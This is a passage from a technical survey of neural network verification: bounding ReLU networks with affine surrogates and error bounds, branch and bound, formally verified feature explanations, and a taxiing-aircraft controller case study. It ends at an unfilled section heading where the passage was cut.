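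A method called Fast-Lin yields such a surrogate for any ReLU network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, give both lines of every ReLU the slope u/(u − l). The two bounds on the output then have the same input coefficients and differ only by a constant. The function halfway between them is an affine surrogate, and half the constant is its error bound. From their expressions for the two bounds it follows that

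ε = ½ · Σ |c_i| · u_i·|l_i| / (u_i − l_i)

The sum runs over the neurons whose input can have either sign, and c_i is the coefficient of neuron i's output when back-substitution reaches it. In the running example there is one such neuron, with c = −1, u = 1 and l = −1, so ε = ½ · ½ = 0.25. Neurons that stay active or inactive throughout X add nothing to the error. Shrinking X therefore reduces ε both by narrowing the range of each remaining neuron and by leaving fewer neurons able to switch.

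Conversely, any affine surrogate g with an error bound ε gives two parallel linear bounds, g − ε and g + ε. If the bounds are parallel, the two descriptions are equivalent. If not, their average can still serve as the surrogate, with half the largest gap as ε, but some information is lost. In the running example with s = 1, the upper bound is 2·x2. The average of the two bounds is 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.25, and its error bound is 0.5, twice that of g. Yet the upper bound alone proves that f never exceeds 2·x2, while g and its error bound only prove a limit of 2·x2 + 0.5.

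Most verifiers compute the two affine functions only to get numerical limits from them, but some algorithms use the functions themselves. For example, the algorithm in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) works with any verifier that supplies affine bounds in terms of the inputs, including CROWN. The same bounding calculation can also check an affine surrogate g fitted to samples, by bounding f − g instead of f.

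### What makes the bounds loose

The slope s of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the best choice depends on the purpose. The area between the two lines is (u − l)·(s·|l| + (1 − s)·u)/2, which is smallest at s = 1 if u > |l| and at s = 0 if u < |l|. CROWN follows this rule and takes s = 1 when u = |l|. Zhang and colleagues measured how far an image can change before the method no longer guarantees its label, and found that this distance was up to 26% larger with CROWN's adaptive rule than with Fast-Lin.

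The rule can give a surrogate a larger error bound than necessary. In the running example, the bound is 0.25 + |s − 0.5|/2, so the rule's choice of s = 1 doubles ε from 0.25 to 0.5. A more recent method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. LeCates and Wu describe how it searches for the slopes that give the tightest limit on an output. For a surrogate, one could instead minimise the largest gap between the bounds. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives valid bounds, so the proof holds even if the search does not find the best one.

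Errors also accumulate with depth, because loose bounds on one layer loosen the bounds on the next. Suppose that another layer computes h = ReLU(f − 1). Linear bounds put f − 1 between −1.5 and 1, so the new ReLU's upper line has slope 0.4. With parallel lines, this ReLU adds 0.6 to the gap and the earlier one adds 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2. The total gap is 0.8, and the error bound is half that, 0.4. Interval limits of −2 and 1 on f − 1 would give an error bound of about 0.417, and the exact limits of −1 and 1 would give 0.375, so the differences are small in this example.

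On small networks, Weng and colleagues could compare their guaranteed distances with exact ones from Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. The exact distances were two to three times as large, but their method ran more than 10,000 times as fast. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 0.99·ln n of the true distance for every network with n neurons. This theorem measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs.

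### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If a case remains inconclusive, the verifier runs the network on the input where the bound was worst. It stops if that input is a counterexample and otherwise splits the case again.

One way to split is to divide the input region. Consider the claim that f never falls below −0.1 on the unit square. The linear lower bound is −0.5 at (0, 0), but f is 0 there, so the point is a spurious counterexample. Halving both sides of the square gives four boxes. In the two off the diagonal, x1 − x2 does not change sign, so the bounds are exact. In the upper right box, the lower bound is 0.75. Only the box at the origin remains unproved, and it needs two more rounds of halving.

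| Side of boxes | Boxes to bound | Boxes proved | Lower bound on f in the box at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 3 | −0.125 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 4 | −0.0625 |

The proof covers the square with 10 boxes. A uniform grid of boxes the size of the smallest would need 64. Tighter bounds also reduce the splitting. With intervals instead of linear bounds, the proof needs 46 boxes, some with sides as short as 1/16.

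Splitting also improves the surrogate. After the first round of halving, each of the four boxes has its own affine bounds. The surrogate is exact in the two boxes off the diagonal, and its error bound is 0.125 in the other two. The four pieces form a decision tree with affine functions at its leaves. A tree with constant leaves on the same four boxes had an error bound of 0.5.

Halving every side of a box with d inputs produces 2^d smaller boxes, and the number of boxes can still grow quickly with d when only one side is halved at a time. Splitting may also never finish if the property holds with no margin. In the running example, it cannot prove that f ≥ 0, because the lower bound on f over a box of side w at the origin is always −w/2. For a fidelity query, it therefore helps to choose an ε slightly above the true maximum error.

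Alternatively, we can split on the phase of a ReLU, with one case for positive input and one for negative. In the running example, f is 2·x2 if the second ReLU is active and x1 + x2 if it is inactive. Neither expression is negative on the square, so two cases prove f ≥ 0. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N combinations of phases, so the splitting always ends. Once every phase is fixed, f is affine and the phases are linear inequalities on the inputs, so a linear program can decide the case. In the worst case this takes exponential time, as it does with SMT solvers, but the hope is that good bounds settle most cases long before every phase is fixed.

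*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two inputs. The property requires the output plus 2.5 to be positive. The first lower bound on that sum is −2.7, with a spurious counterexample. Splitting on one ReLU gives two cases with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, again with spurious counterexamples. A second split gives four cases. The bounds prove the property in two of them, one remains open, and the last contains a genuine counterexample, so the property is false.

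Ordinary branch and bound handles cases in the order they arise. The method of Fukuda and colleagues prioritises cases that have already been split many times and cases whose bound is far below zero, since both are signs that a counterexample may be genuine. In the example, it handles the case with a bound of −2.65 first and never has to split the other. Across 552 problems with image classifiers, it was up to 24.7 times as fast as existing verifiers. Most of this advantage depends on a counterexample existing, because if the property is true, every case needs a proof and the order matters much less.

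### Trees and polynomials

Interval evaluation can also check statement (A), and how well it works depends on the type of surrogate. It is exact for a single decision tree with constant leaves and one threshold per split. The program finds the leaves whose boxes overlap X and takes the smallest and largest of their values. For the four-leaf tree with constant leaves, the smallest value minus the error bound is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is also the true minimum of f. For an ensemble, adding the trees' ranges gives the quick but sometimes loose bounds that VoTE uses.

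Bounding a polynomial loses the same information as bounding a network, because one variable usually appears in several terms. On the interval from 0 to 1, x − x² ranges from 0 to 0.25. Evaluating the terms separately gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Writing the polynomial as x·(1 − x) improves this to [0, 1], and writing it as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² gives the exact range, because x then appears only once. Halving the interval helps less than rewriting the polynomial. The original form then gives [−0.25, 0.5] on the left half and [−0.5, 0.75] on the right.

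Noise variables remove the need to find a good form. Substituting x = 0.5 + 0.5·n into x − x² cancels the terms in n and leaves 0.25 − 0.25·n². This gives exact bounds as long as the program restricts n² to between 0 and 1. Polynomials with more variables rarely simplify this well, and Taylor and Bernstein methods bound them more systematically.

The computed bounds depend on how a function is written. Interval analysis of the running example f gives [−1, 2] when f is written as a network, but [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], which is its exact range, when f is written as x2 + min(x1, x2).

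### How current verifiers combine these methods

Modern verifiers run the cheap methods first and use the results to limit the expensive ones. LeCates and Wu describe the sequence in Luna, their program for computing bounds:

1. Intervals pass through the whole network and identify the ReLUs that can switch.
2. Back-substitution tightens the limits on the inputs of those ReLUs. Luna skips this for a layer where no ReLU can switch.
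3. A final back-substitution starts from the output and gives the CROWN bounds.
4. If α-CROWN is in use, gradient descent adjusts the slopes and repeats the back-substitution, with separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds.

A faster variant skips the second step and accepts looser bounds. Luna also adds the property to the network as one more affine layer. To show that output y1 never exceeds y2, it bounds y1 − y2 directly instead of comparing two separate ranges. This accounts for the inputs that both outputs share.

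Complete verifiers use the same bounds as one component. LeCates and Wu list about ten current tools, including α-β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, and report that all use some form of abstract interpretation, either alone or inside a search over cases. DeepPoly came with a refinement called trace partitioning, which analyses groups of cases separately. Singh, Gehr and their co-authors used it to prove that a network's prediction stays the same when the image is rotated.

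No single kind of shape is best for every network. In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) built Neuton, a tool that turns a short description of a bounding method into a program. They used it to run eight methods on 32 networks. A new method, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 and at least as fast on half. Tools like this could make it easier to design bounds for surrogates, where the aim is a small gap between the two affine functions rather than a tight limit on one output.

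Luna and other leading tools compute their bounds in floating-point arithmetic, and LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees hold only up to rounding errors. A strict proof would have to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or increase ε to allow for rounding error.

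## Which certified properties carry over from the surrogate to the network

A property of the surrogate g carries over to the network f if it still holds when every output of g changes by up to ε. Limits on the output and comparisons between class scores carry over when g satisfies them with enough margin. Statements about slopes generally do not, because two functions can stay within ε of each other and still have very different slopes.

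### Output ranges

For an output range, the property is a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x in X. It is enough to prove a tighter range for g:

a + ε ≤ g(x) ≤ b − ε for every x in X

Both the upper and lower limits follow as before, because f is always within ε of g. Large violations carry over too, because f(x) exceeds b wherever g(x) exceeds b + ε.

In the running example, f = x2 + min(x1, x2) on the unit square. The affine surrogate g = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25 ranges from −0.25 to 1.75 and has an error bound of ε = 0.25, so f must lie between −0.5 and 2. This proves f ≤ 2.1 but not f ≥ −0.1, although both are true. The four-leaf tree has twice the error bound, ε = 0.5, but its leaf values range only from 0.5 to 1.5, so f must lie between 0 and 2. This is the exact range of f, and it proves both properties.

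The guaranteed range for f is 2ε wider than the surrogate's range. Its width is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for g and 1 + 1 = 2 for the tree, so the tree gives a tighter range despite its larger error, because its output varies less. An affine function can give the same range as the tree. The function x2 + 0.5 differs from f by min(x1, x2) − 0.5, so its error bound is also 0.5, and it ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The affine function with the smallest possible ε is therefore not the best affine function for proving a lower limit. The best surrogate for that purpose is the one whose minimum minus ε is largest.

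A network with several outputs needs a surrogate and an error bound for each. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) describes a property that covers all 81 outputs of the Airbus stress network. When the inputs vary by up to 5%, each output must stay between a lower and an upper limit that depend on the test point. The network violated this property at about 45% of 1,000 test points, so no surrogate could have proved it there. Attacks found all of the violations.

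### What a spurious counterexample tells the user

To prove f ≥ −0.1 through g, a solver looks for a point where g(x) − 0.25 < −0.1. Suppose it returns (0, 0), the spurious counterexample from the branch-and-bound example. The lower bound there is −0.5, which is 0.5 below the true output of 0. This excess has two parts:

f(x) − (g(x) − ε) = (f(x) − g(x)) + ε

At (0, 0), each part is 0.25. The first part arises because g is too low at this point, and a surrogate that fits better there would reduce it. The second part is the allowance for error, which depends on the worst point in X. For a lower limit, the worst points are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where g is too high by 0.25. Splitting X reduces the second part because the piece around (0, 0) then gets its own error bound.

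Either remedy works here. Replacing g with x2 + 0.5 removes the excess at (0, 0), because that function is too high there by exactly its error bound. Three rounds of splitting in half are also enough, as in the branch-and-bound example. Excluding only the returned point would achieve little, since the solver could return another point right next to it.

If f violates the property at the returned point, the surrogate needs no refinement, however poor it is. Researchers in program verification call this loop of checking, testing and refining counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

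### Unchanged labels

A classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. The property that label c wins throughout X is

f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0 for every x in X and every other label j

Suppose the network's margin f_c − f_j and the surrogate's margin g_c − g_j differ by at most ε_cj everywhere in X. If g_c(x) − g_j(x) > ε_cj for all x in X, then f_c(x) − f_j(x) > ε_cj − ε_cj = 0, so the network scores label c higher than label j throughout X.

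The sum of the two scores' own error bounds is always a valid ε_cj, but it may be much larger than necessary. Suppose the running example f is the score for label A and min(x1, x2) is the score for label B. A network can compute the second score as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), using the same ReLU that appears in f. The affine surrogates are g for label A and 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25 for label B, each with an error bound of 0.25. The difference between the surrogates is x2. The separate error bounds add up to 0.5, so they prove label A only where x2 is above 0.5. But the true gap between the scores is exactly x2, because the two errors are equal and cancel. Bounding the error of the gap directly gives ε_AB = 0 and proves label A wherever x2 is positive.

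For a classifier that outputs the probability of one label and compares it with 0.5, g must stay above 0.5 + ε or below 0.5 − ε. Some surrogates output only a label, so there is no margin to compare with an error. For these, the fidelity query checks whether f and g always assign the same label. If g assigns label A on all of X, this is equivalent to checking whether f always assigns label A, so the surrogate saves no work.

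### Conditional rules

A conditional rule has the form "if x lies in R, then f(x) lies in Y", where R is a subset of X. Since f and g take the same inputs, the condition is the same for both. The transfer rule for ranges or labels therefore applies with R in place of X, and the error bound only has to hold on R.

The better surrogate can depend on the rule. For example, consider the rule "if x2 ≤ 0.25, then f(x) ≤ 0.9". When x2 ≤ 0.25, g is at most 0.625, and adding its error bound of 0.25 gives 0.875, which proves the rule. The tree still has a leaf value of 0.5 there, and adding its error bound of 0.5 gives 1, which is too high to prove the rule.

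A condition on the inputs can also make the error one-sided. Where x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.2, f − g = 0.25 − |x1 − x2|/2 lies between 0.15 and 0.25. Since g is at least −0.25, f is at least −0.25 + 0.15 = −0.1 on this strip. The surrogate is therefore enough to prove the limit on f there, though not on the whole square.

A rule whose condition refers to an output needs a margin in both the condition and the conclusion. To prove "if f_1(x) ≥ t, then f_2(x) ≤ s", it is enough to prove "if g_1(x) ≥ t − ε, then g_2(x) ≤ s − ε". Any point with f_1(x) ≥ t satisfies the weaker condition on g_1, so g_2(x) is at most s − ε and f_2(x) is at most s. Without the margin in the condition, the proof would miss points where f_1 reaches t but g_1 is slightly below it.

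### Monotonicity and slopes

A function is monotone in input i if raising that input never lowers the output:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ is equal to x except that x′_i ≥ x_i

Ducoffe lists monotonicity in some of the inputs as a requirement for networks that replace simulators. An affine surrogate is monotone in an input if its weight on that input is not negative, which is trivial to check, but this check gives little information about the network f.

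In the running example, g gives x1 a weight of 0.5 everywhere. Where x1 exceeds x2, f = 2·x2, so its slope in x1 is 0. Where x1 is smaller than x2, f = x1 + x2, so its slope in x1 is 1. The weight of 0.5 is the average slope over the square, but f does not have that slope anywhere. The four-leaf tree cannot be used to find the slope of f either, because the tree's own slope is zero except at the jumps between leaves.

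Here f is monotone, but staying within ε of g does not guarantee monotonicity. The function g + 0.25·sin(20·x1) also stays within 0.25 of g, and its slope in x1 is 0.5 + 5·cos(20·x1), which ranges from −4.5 to 5.5. Adding ε·sin(kx) changes a function by at most ε but changes its slope by up to ε·k, so a large enough k reverses any slope, however small ε is. ReLU networks can do the same with a zigzag.

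A weaker statement about large steps does carry over. If g has weight w on input i and the input rises by t, then

f(x′) − f(x) ≥ w·t − 2·ε

because each of the two outputs can be off by ε. The right-hand side is not negative once t reaches 2ε/w. For x2, where w = 1.5, this means that raising x2 by at least a third cannot lower f. For x1, with w = 0.5, the guarantee covers only a step across the whole square.

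Gaudel and colleagues show that the surrogate weights in their variant of LIME approach the slopes of f as the region around an input shrinks, provided that the samples come from a continuous distribution that narrows onto the input and that f has a gradient there. The original LIME lacks this property because its surrogate weights can vanish when the kernel is narrow. The result for the variant is a limit at one point and does not bound the error in the slopes for a region of a given size. For a ReLU network, if the region is small enough that no ReLU switches within it, f is affine there and an exact surrogate has the same weights.

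Proving monotonicity on a larger region requires information about the slopes of f itself, such as bounds on its derivatives. The slope of a ReLU is 0 where the neuron is inactive and 1 where it is active, so interval arithmetic can bound the derivatives through the chain rule, just as it bounds the network's outputs. In the running example, the first ReLU is always active. If s is the slope of the second, then the slope of f is 1 − s in x1 and 1 + s in x2. Since s is between 0 and 1, these slopes lie in [0, 1] and [1, 2], which proves that f is monotone in both inputs.

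A bound δ on the difference between the slopes of f and g would also be enough, if g's slope is at least δ. Here δ is 0.5 for both inputs and g's weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so the condition holds. But computing δ requires bounding the slopes of f, and those bounds make g unnecessary.

Alternatively, a solver can compare two copies of the network by searching for x and x′ in X that differ only in input i, with x′_i ≥ x_i and f(x′) < f(x). If no such pair exists, f is monotone in input i. Kumar used this kind of query on tree ensembles. For a ReLU network, the query stays within linear arithmetic but doubles the number of ReLUs that may switch.

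### The influence of a feature

People often read the weights of a local surrogate as each feature's influence on the prediction. If influence means slope, the weights can have the errors just described. Another common measure of influence, the Shapley value, is calculated by comparing outputs instead of slopes, and a transfer rule exists for it.

The Shapley value of feature i compares the input x with background inputs, usually a sample of the training data. For a set S of features, v(S) is the average output when the features in S take their values from x and the rest take theirs from a background input. Then

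φ_i = Σ λ(S)·(v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S without feature i, and the weights λ(S) depend on the size of S and add up to 1. If X is a box that contains x and every background input, it also contains all the mixtures. Replacing f with g then changes each v by at most ε, each difference by at most 2ε, and the weighted average by at most 2ε.

The 2ε limit is tight. For x = (1, 0) and the single background input (0, 0), f outputs 0 on every mixture, so the Shapley value of x1 is 0. For g it is 0.5, a difference of exactly 2ε. A surrogate is therefore useful only for Shapley values well above 2ε, and ε tends to be large because X has to contain the background data as well as the neighbourhood of x.

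*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds Shapley values on the network directly. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, starts with all the sets S in one group. It represents the absence or presence of each feature by a number between 0 and 1, then uses linear bound propagation to bound how much feature i can change the output for any set in the group. Multiplying these bounds by the group's total weight gives bounds on the Shapley value. If they are too far apart, the algorithm splits the group into sets with and without some other feature and repeats the calculation. Groups on which the effect of feature i is linear need no further splitting.

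On tabular data, VeriSHAP computed exact values for up to 2^25 sets of features, taking a median of 316 seconds at that size. The standard exact method, which goes through every set, was faster up to about 2^20 sets but ran out of memory beyond that. The number of sets doesn't reliably predict the difficulty, since VeriSHAP took 13 seconds to bound the values to within 10% of the network's output on one data set with 60 features, but failed to reach tight bounds on three data sets with fewer features. On an image divided into 64 patches, it found the exact values in 34 seconds because the output was the same for many of the 2^64 sets.

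### Explanations as sets of features

Formal explanations usually take a different form. An explanation of the label c that f gives to x is a set S of features such that

f(z) has label c for every z in X with z_i = x_i for all i in S

A set of features is sufficient if, when they are fixed, the other features can take any values in X without changing the label. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the interesting sets are the minimal ones, from which no feature can be dropped.

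Sufficiency carries over by the same rule as labels. Fixing the features in S leaves a smaller region, and S is sufficient for f if g's gap exceeds the error bound throughout that region. Minimality carries over less reliably. Suppose the running example labels an input "high" when f is above 0.5, and take x = (0.5, 0.8), where f is 1.3. If x2 stays at 0.8 and x1 varies, g − 0.25 is at least 0.7, so x2 alone is sufficient for f. Fixing only x1 is not sufficient for f, since g + 0.25 is 0.25 at (0.5, 0).

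If the threshold is raised to 0.75, fixing x2 is still sufficient for f, which stays at or above 0.8, but the surrogate's lower bound of 0.7 no longer proves it. The smallest set that g can certify contains both features. A surrogate with an error bound can prove that a set is sufficient for f, but that set may include features that f does not need.

Without an error bound, even sufficiency does not carry over. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) uses a random forest as a surrogate and computes exact explanations on it. These explanations are proven for the forest, but Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that guarantees obtained from surrogates in this way need not hold for the original model.

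### Formal checks of heuristic explanations

A solver can test whether the features named by a heuristic explanation are sufficient by searching for an input that has the same values for those features but a different label. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) applies this test to LIME and to Anchor, a successor to LIME that returns a rule instead of weights. The models were boosted trees, with 50 trees of depth 3 per label. In one example, the model labelled a pit viper a reptile, according to Anchor because it has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same data also fits this description, but the model labels it an amphibian.

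The table gives the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

| Data set | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Loans (lending) | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending (compas) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Credit (german) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Checking an explanation took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average. The solver could also repair a refuted explanation by starting with all the features and removing as many as possible, beginning with those outside the original explanation. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation is no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

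How damaging these figures are depends on what each method claims about its explanations. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that the test is fair, because Anchor defines an explanation as a set of features for which changes to the other features do not matter. However, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced the approach, aims for a precision of about 95%, so a single counterexample does not contradict its claim. LIME returns weights and does not claim sufficiency. Ignatiev and colleagues asked it for as many features as a known minimal explanation contained, so at least one set of that size was sufficient.

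The test also covered the whole input space rather than a region around x, including inputs that could never occur. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reduces this problem by excluding inputs that contradict patterns in the data. It tests binarised neural networks as well as boosted trees and decision lists. In its results with these exclusions, the share of correct explanations is more than 80% for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. The heuristics look better than in the earlier test.

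The feature rankings of LIME and SHAP also disagree with formal explanations. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared them on network attack data, using an overlap measure that gives 1 for identical rankings. LIME averaged 0.37 and SHAP 0.39. Running LIME twice on the same input never produced the same ranking.

### Proving explanations on the network

VeriX (2023) finds a sufficient set for a neural network by going through the features one at a time. It lets the current feature vary together with all those it has already freed and uses a verifier to check whether the label can change. If the label cannot change, the feature stays free; otherwise it is added to the set. VeriX+ (2024) uses binary search to free several features per query.

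The features have to vary together because their effects can combine. Suppose the running example labels an input "low" when f is at most 1.5, and take x = (0, 0). If only x1 varies, f stays at 0, and if only x2 varies, f reaches at most 1, so each feature looks irrelevant on its own. But when both vary, f reaches 2 and the label changes.

Computing these explanations takes at least one verification query per feature, which is slow for large networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) saves time by reusing the cases into which branch and bound split the previous query. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising point of the last search and varies only the newly freed feature. On a network with 20 ReLUs that recognises handwritten digits, this method took an average of 21 seconds per image, compared with 183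 for processing features one at a time and 65 for binary search. All three methods gave explanations of the same size. The verifier did not split any cases on this network, so most of the saving came from the narrower search for counterexamples. On networks with 100 ReLUs that recognise traffic signs and photographs, reusing cases made binary search at least 1.7 times as fast.

Many queries time out on larger networks. When this happens, the usual procedure adds the feature to the explanation, although it may be irrelevant. De Palma and colleagues instead mark the feature as unknown and let it vary in later queries, where the larger region makes counterexamples easier to find. Their explanations distinguish features with a counterexample from those marked as unknown. The table shows averages. Those for 20 and 100 ReLUs come from the usual procedure, which has no separate group for timeouts.

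| ReLUs | Images | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in explanation | Of these, unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Digits | 0.1 | 71 | – | 21 s |
| 100 | Digits | 0.2 | 83 | – | 48 s |
| 100 | Traffic signs | 0.1 | 287 | – | 30 s |
| about 25,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 613 s |
| about 230,000 | Digits | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 4,447 s |
| about 230,000 | Photographs | 16/255 | 733 | 266 | 6,533 s |

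On the largest digit network, the usual procedure took 14,318 seconds per image and found no counterexamples. Its explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels, with no evidence that any was necessary. The new procedure gave slightly larger explanations but found counterexamples for 207 pixels. These results come from only three images, and the two largest networks were specially trained in a way that makes them easier to verify.

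The FAME method of Boumazouza and colleagues frees many pixels with a single calculation. Linear bound propagation gives an affine upper bound on f_i − f_c for each rival label i. Let B_i be the value of this bound at x, and let c_ij be the most that pixel j can add to it. If

B_i + Σ c_ij ≤ 0 for every rival label i

where the sum runs over a set of pixels, then all of those pixels can vary together without a rival overtaking label c. The affine bound acts as a surrogate that already includes its error. In the "low" example, the upper bound f ≤ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 gives contributions of 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. Either one alone fits within the limit of 1.5, but their sum of 2 does not, so the test correctly refuses to free both.

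FAME frees pixels greedily, starting with those that use up the least margin. It then recomputes the bounds, assuming that only a limited number of further pixels can change. This tightens the bounds, so it can free more pixels. For a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, FAME found explanations of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds on average, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. For a fully connected network on the same task, it took 5 seconds instead of 56, but its explanations were larger, with 333 pixels instead of 313. FAME's explanations are sufficient but may not be minimal. A final run of VeriX+ can remove the unnecessary pixels. For the convolutional digit network, this reduced the average from 122 to 114 pixels and raised the time from 5.6 to 34 seconds.

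Neither method guarantees the smallest possible set. Dropping features until no more can be removed gives a minimal set, but a different order might give a smaller one. Finding the smallest set is much harder for general networks than for neural additive models, which sum the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. In these models, the most that each feature can lower the score does not depend on the other features, so one can free the features with the smallest effects first and stop before their total would change the label. Affine surrogates are the simplest case, as long as the margin allows for ε.

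Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the problem becomes as hard as for general networks when some of the small networks take several features at once, even with a fixed limit on the number of features per small network. Under standard assumptions, it then needs exponentially many verification queries in the worst case.

They offer two ways around this. If the interactions form small separate groups of features, each group can act as a single unit, and the method still finds the smallest sufficient set. Otherwise, one can use a stricter test of sufficiency, which allows the same free feature to take different values in different small networks. Any set that passes this test is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller sufficient set may fail it.

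Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine data sets, using models that combine at most two features at a time. With separate groups, their explanations were smaller on average on every data set than those from two methods that drop features one by one. For a credit data set, their explanations contained 31% of the features and took 216 seconds to compute, compared with 55% and 1,620 seconds for the better of the two alternatives. Under the stronger definition, their explanations were the smallest on only four data sets but were still usually the fastest to compute.

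## Proving that a local linear model stays close to the network

The error bound of 0.25 in the running example came from a short hand calculation. For a trained network, one usually guesses a bound from samples, then runs a verifier to confirm or refute it. If the verifier refutes the guess, one tries again with a better surrogate, a larger error bound or a smaller region.

### The fit, check and refine loop

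The loop has six steps:

1. Choose the input region X.
2. Draw samples from X and run f on them.
3. Fit g to the results.
4. Take the largest error on the samples as a first guess for ε.
5. Ask a verifier for a point in X where |f − g| is larger than ε.
6. If there is no such point, ε is proved. Otherwise add the point to the samples, widen ε or split X, and repeat.

Suppose we run this loop on f = x2 + min(x1, x2), starting with four samples at (¼, ¼), (¼, ¾), (¾, ¼) and (¾, ¾). In step 3 we use a linear program to find the affine function with the smallest maximum error on the samples. Least squares is less suitable because one added counterexample among thousands of samples would hardly change the fit. In step 6 we always add the point.

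| Round | Samples | Fitted g | Largest error on samples | Largest error on the square | Point returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 5 | 0.333·x1 + 1.667·x2 − 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.5 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |

The first guess is too small by a factor of three, because no sample lies near the corners where the error is largest. Adding (1, 0) then makes the surrogate worse on the square as a whole, because the new fit tilts towards that corner and moves away from the opposite one. The loop reaches the g of the earlier sections only after both corners are among the samples, and the third query proves the error bound for g.

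The table applies to a verifier that returns the point with the largest error each time. An SMT solver may return any point that breaks the bound, so the loop can take more rounds. A MILP solver that maximises the error avoids this.

Widening ε would have ended the loop sooner. The first surrogate has a valid error bound of 0.375, so we could have kept it and accepted the looser guarantee. Separate lower and upper limits would make that guarantee tighter, since f − g lies between −0.375 and 0.125 for the first surrogate. This interval has width 0.5, the same as the final surrogate's interval from −0.25 to 0.25, because the two surrogates differ only by a constant. Widening helps little, though, when the slopes of g are wrong, as in the second round.

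When no single affine function is accurate enough, splitting is the only one of the three remedies that works. Suppose the property requires ε = 0.2. No affine function achieves this on the whole square, but halving both sides to make four boxes reduces the error bound to at most 0.125 in each box.

The verifier may also run out of time without an answer. Widening ε or splitting X often helps in this case too.

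### A linear model of a taxiing aircraft

ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, used local linear models to analyse a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes pictures of the taxiway. From each picture, the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and the error θ in its heading. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ. The aircraft rolls at a constant 5 metres per second and changes position and heading according to

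p′ = v·sin θ and θ′ = (v/L)·tan φ

where v is the speed and L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels. The aim was to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that the controller steers it towards the centre.

In an earlier analysis of this system, Katz and colleagues (2022) assumed that the controller sets a new angle once per second and holds it in between. Controllers usually perform better if they act more often, but they are also harder to verify. The analysis has to overestimate the set of possible positions at every step, and the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess accumulates much faster at 100 steps per second than at one.

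ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore modelled a controller that acts continuously. Existing tools could not analyse it directly. Some compute the states that a system of differential equations can reach, and others bound the outputs of a network, but none could handle differential equations with a network inside them. Their solution was to replace the network, in each small part of the state space, with

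φ = A·x + b + u, where U_lb ≤ u ≤ U_ub

Here x is the state of the aircraft, and u is an unknown disturbance that can take any value between its limits at any moment. If the limits cover the whole difference between the network and the linear function, every path of the original system is also a path of the simplified one, so a proof that the simplified system is safe also applies to the original.

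They divided each of the two state variables into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 cells, and built a model for each cell as follows.

The aircraft can leave its cell during a time step, so the linear model has to be valid on a larger region. The size of that region depends on where the aircraft can go, but computing this requires the linear model. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore estimated the region by simulating random paths from the cell. They drew a boundary around all the start and end points and enlarged it by a fixed percentage in case the simulations had missed the extremes.

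Linear regression on this region gave A and b. U_lb and U_ub were the smallest and largest differences between the network and the linear function.

A program called CORA computed which cells the aircraft could reach within the time step. These results became the arrows in a graph with one node per cell.

**Containment check.** The program also recorded where the aircraft could be during the time step, not just at the end. If any of these positions lay outside the region, the linear model might not be valid there, so the program enlarged the region and repeated the fit and all later steps. It kept the arrows from the failed attempts, which is safe because extra arrows only add possible paths.

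The containment check removes the dependence on which simulations happen to be run, but only if the uncertainty limits are correct. If the limits are too narrow, the computation may miss some positions, and the check can pass when it should fail.

### Closed-loop results

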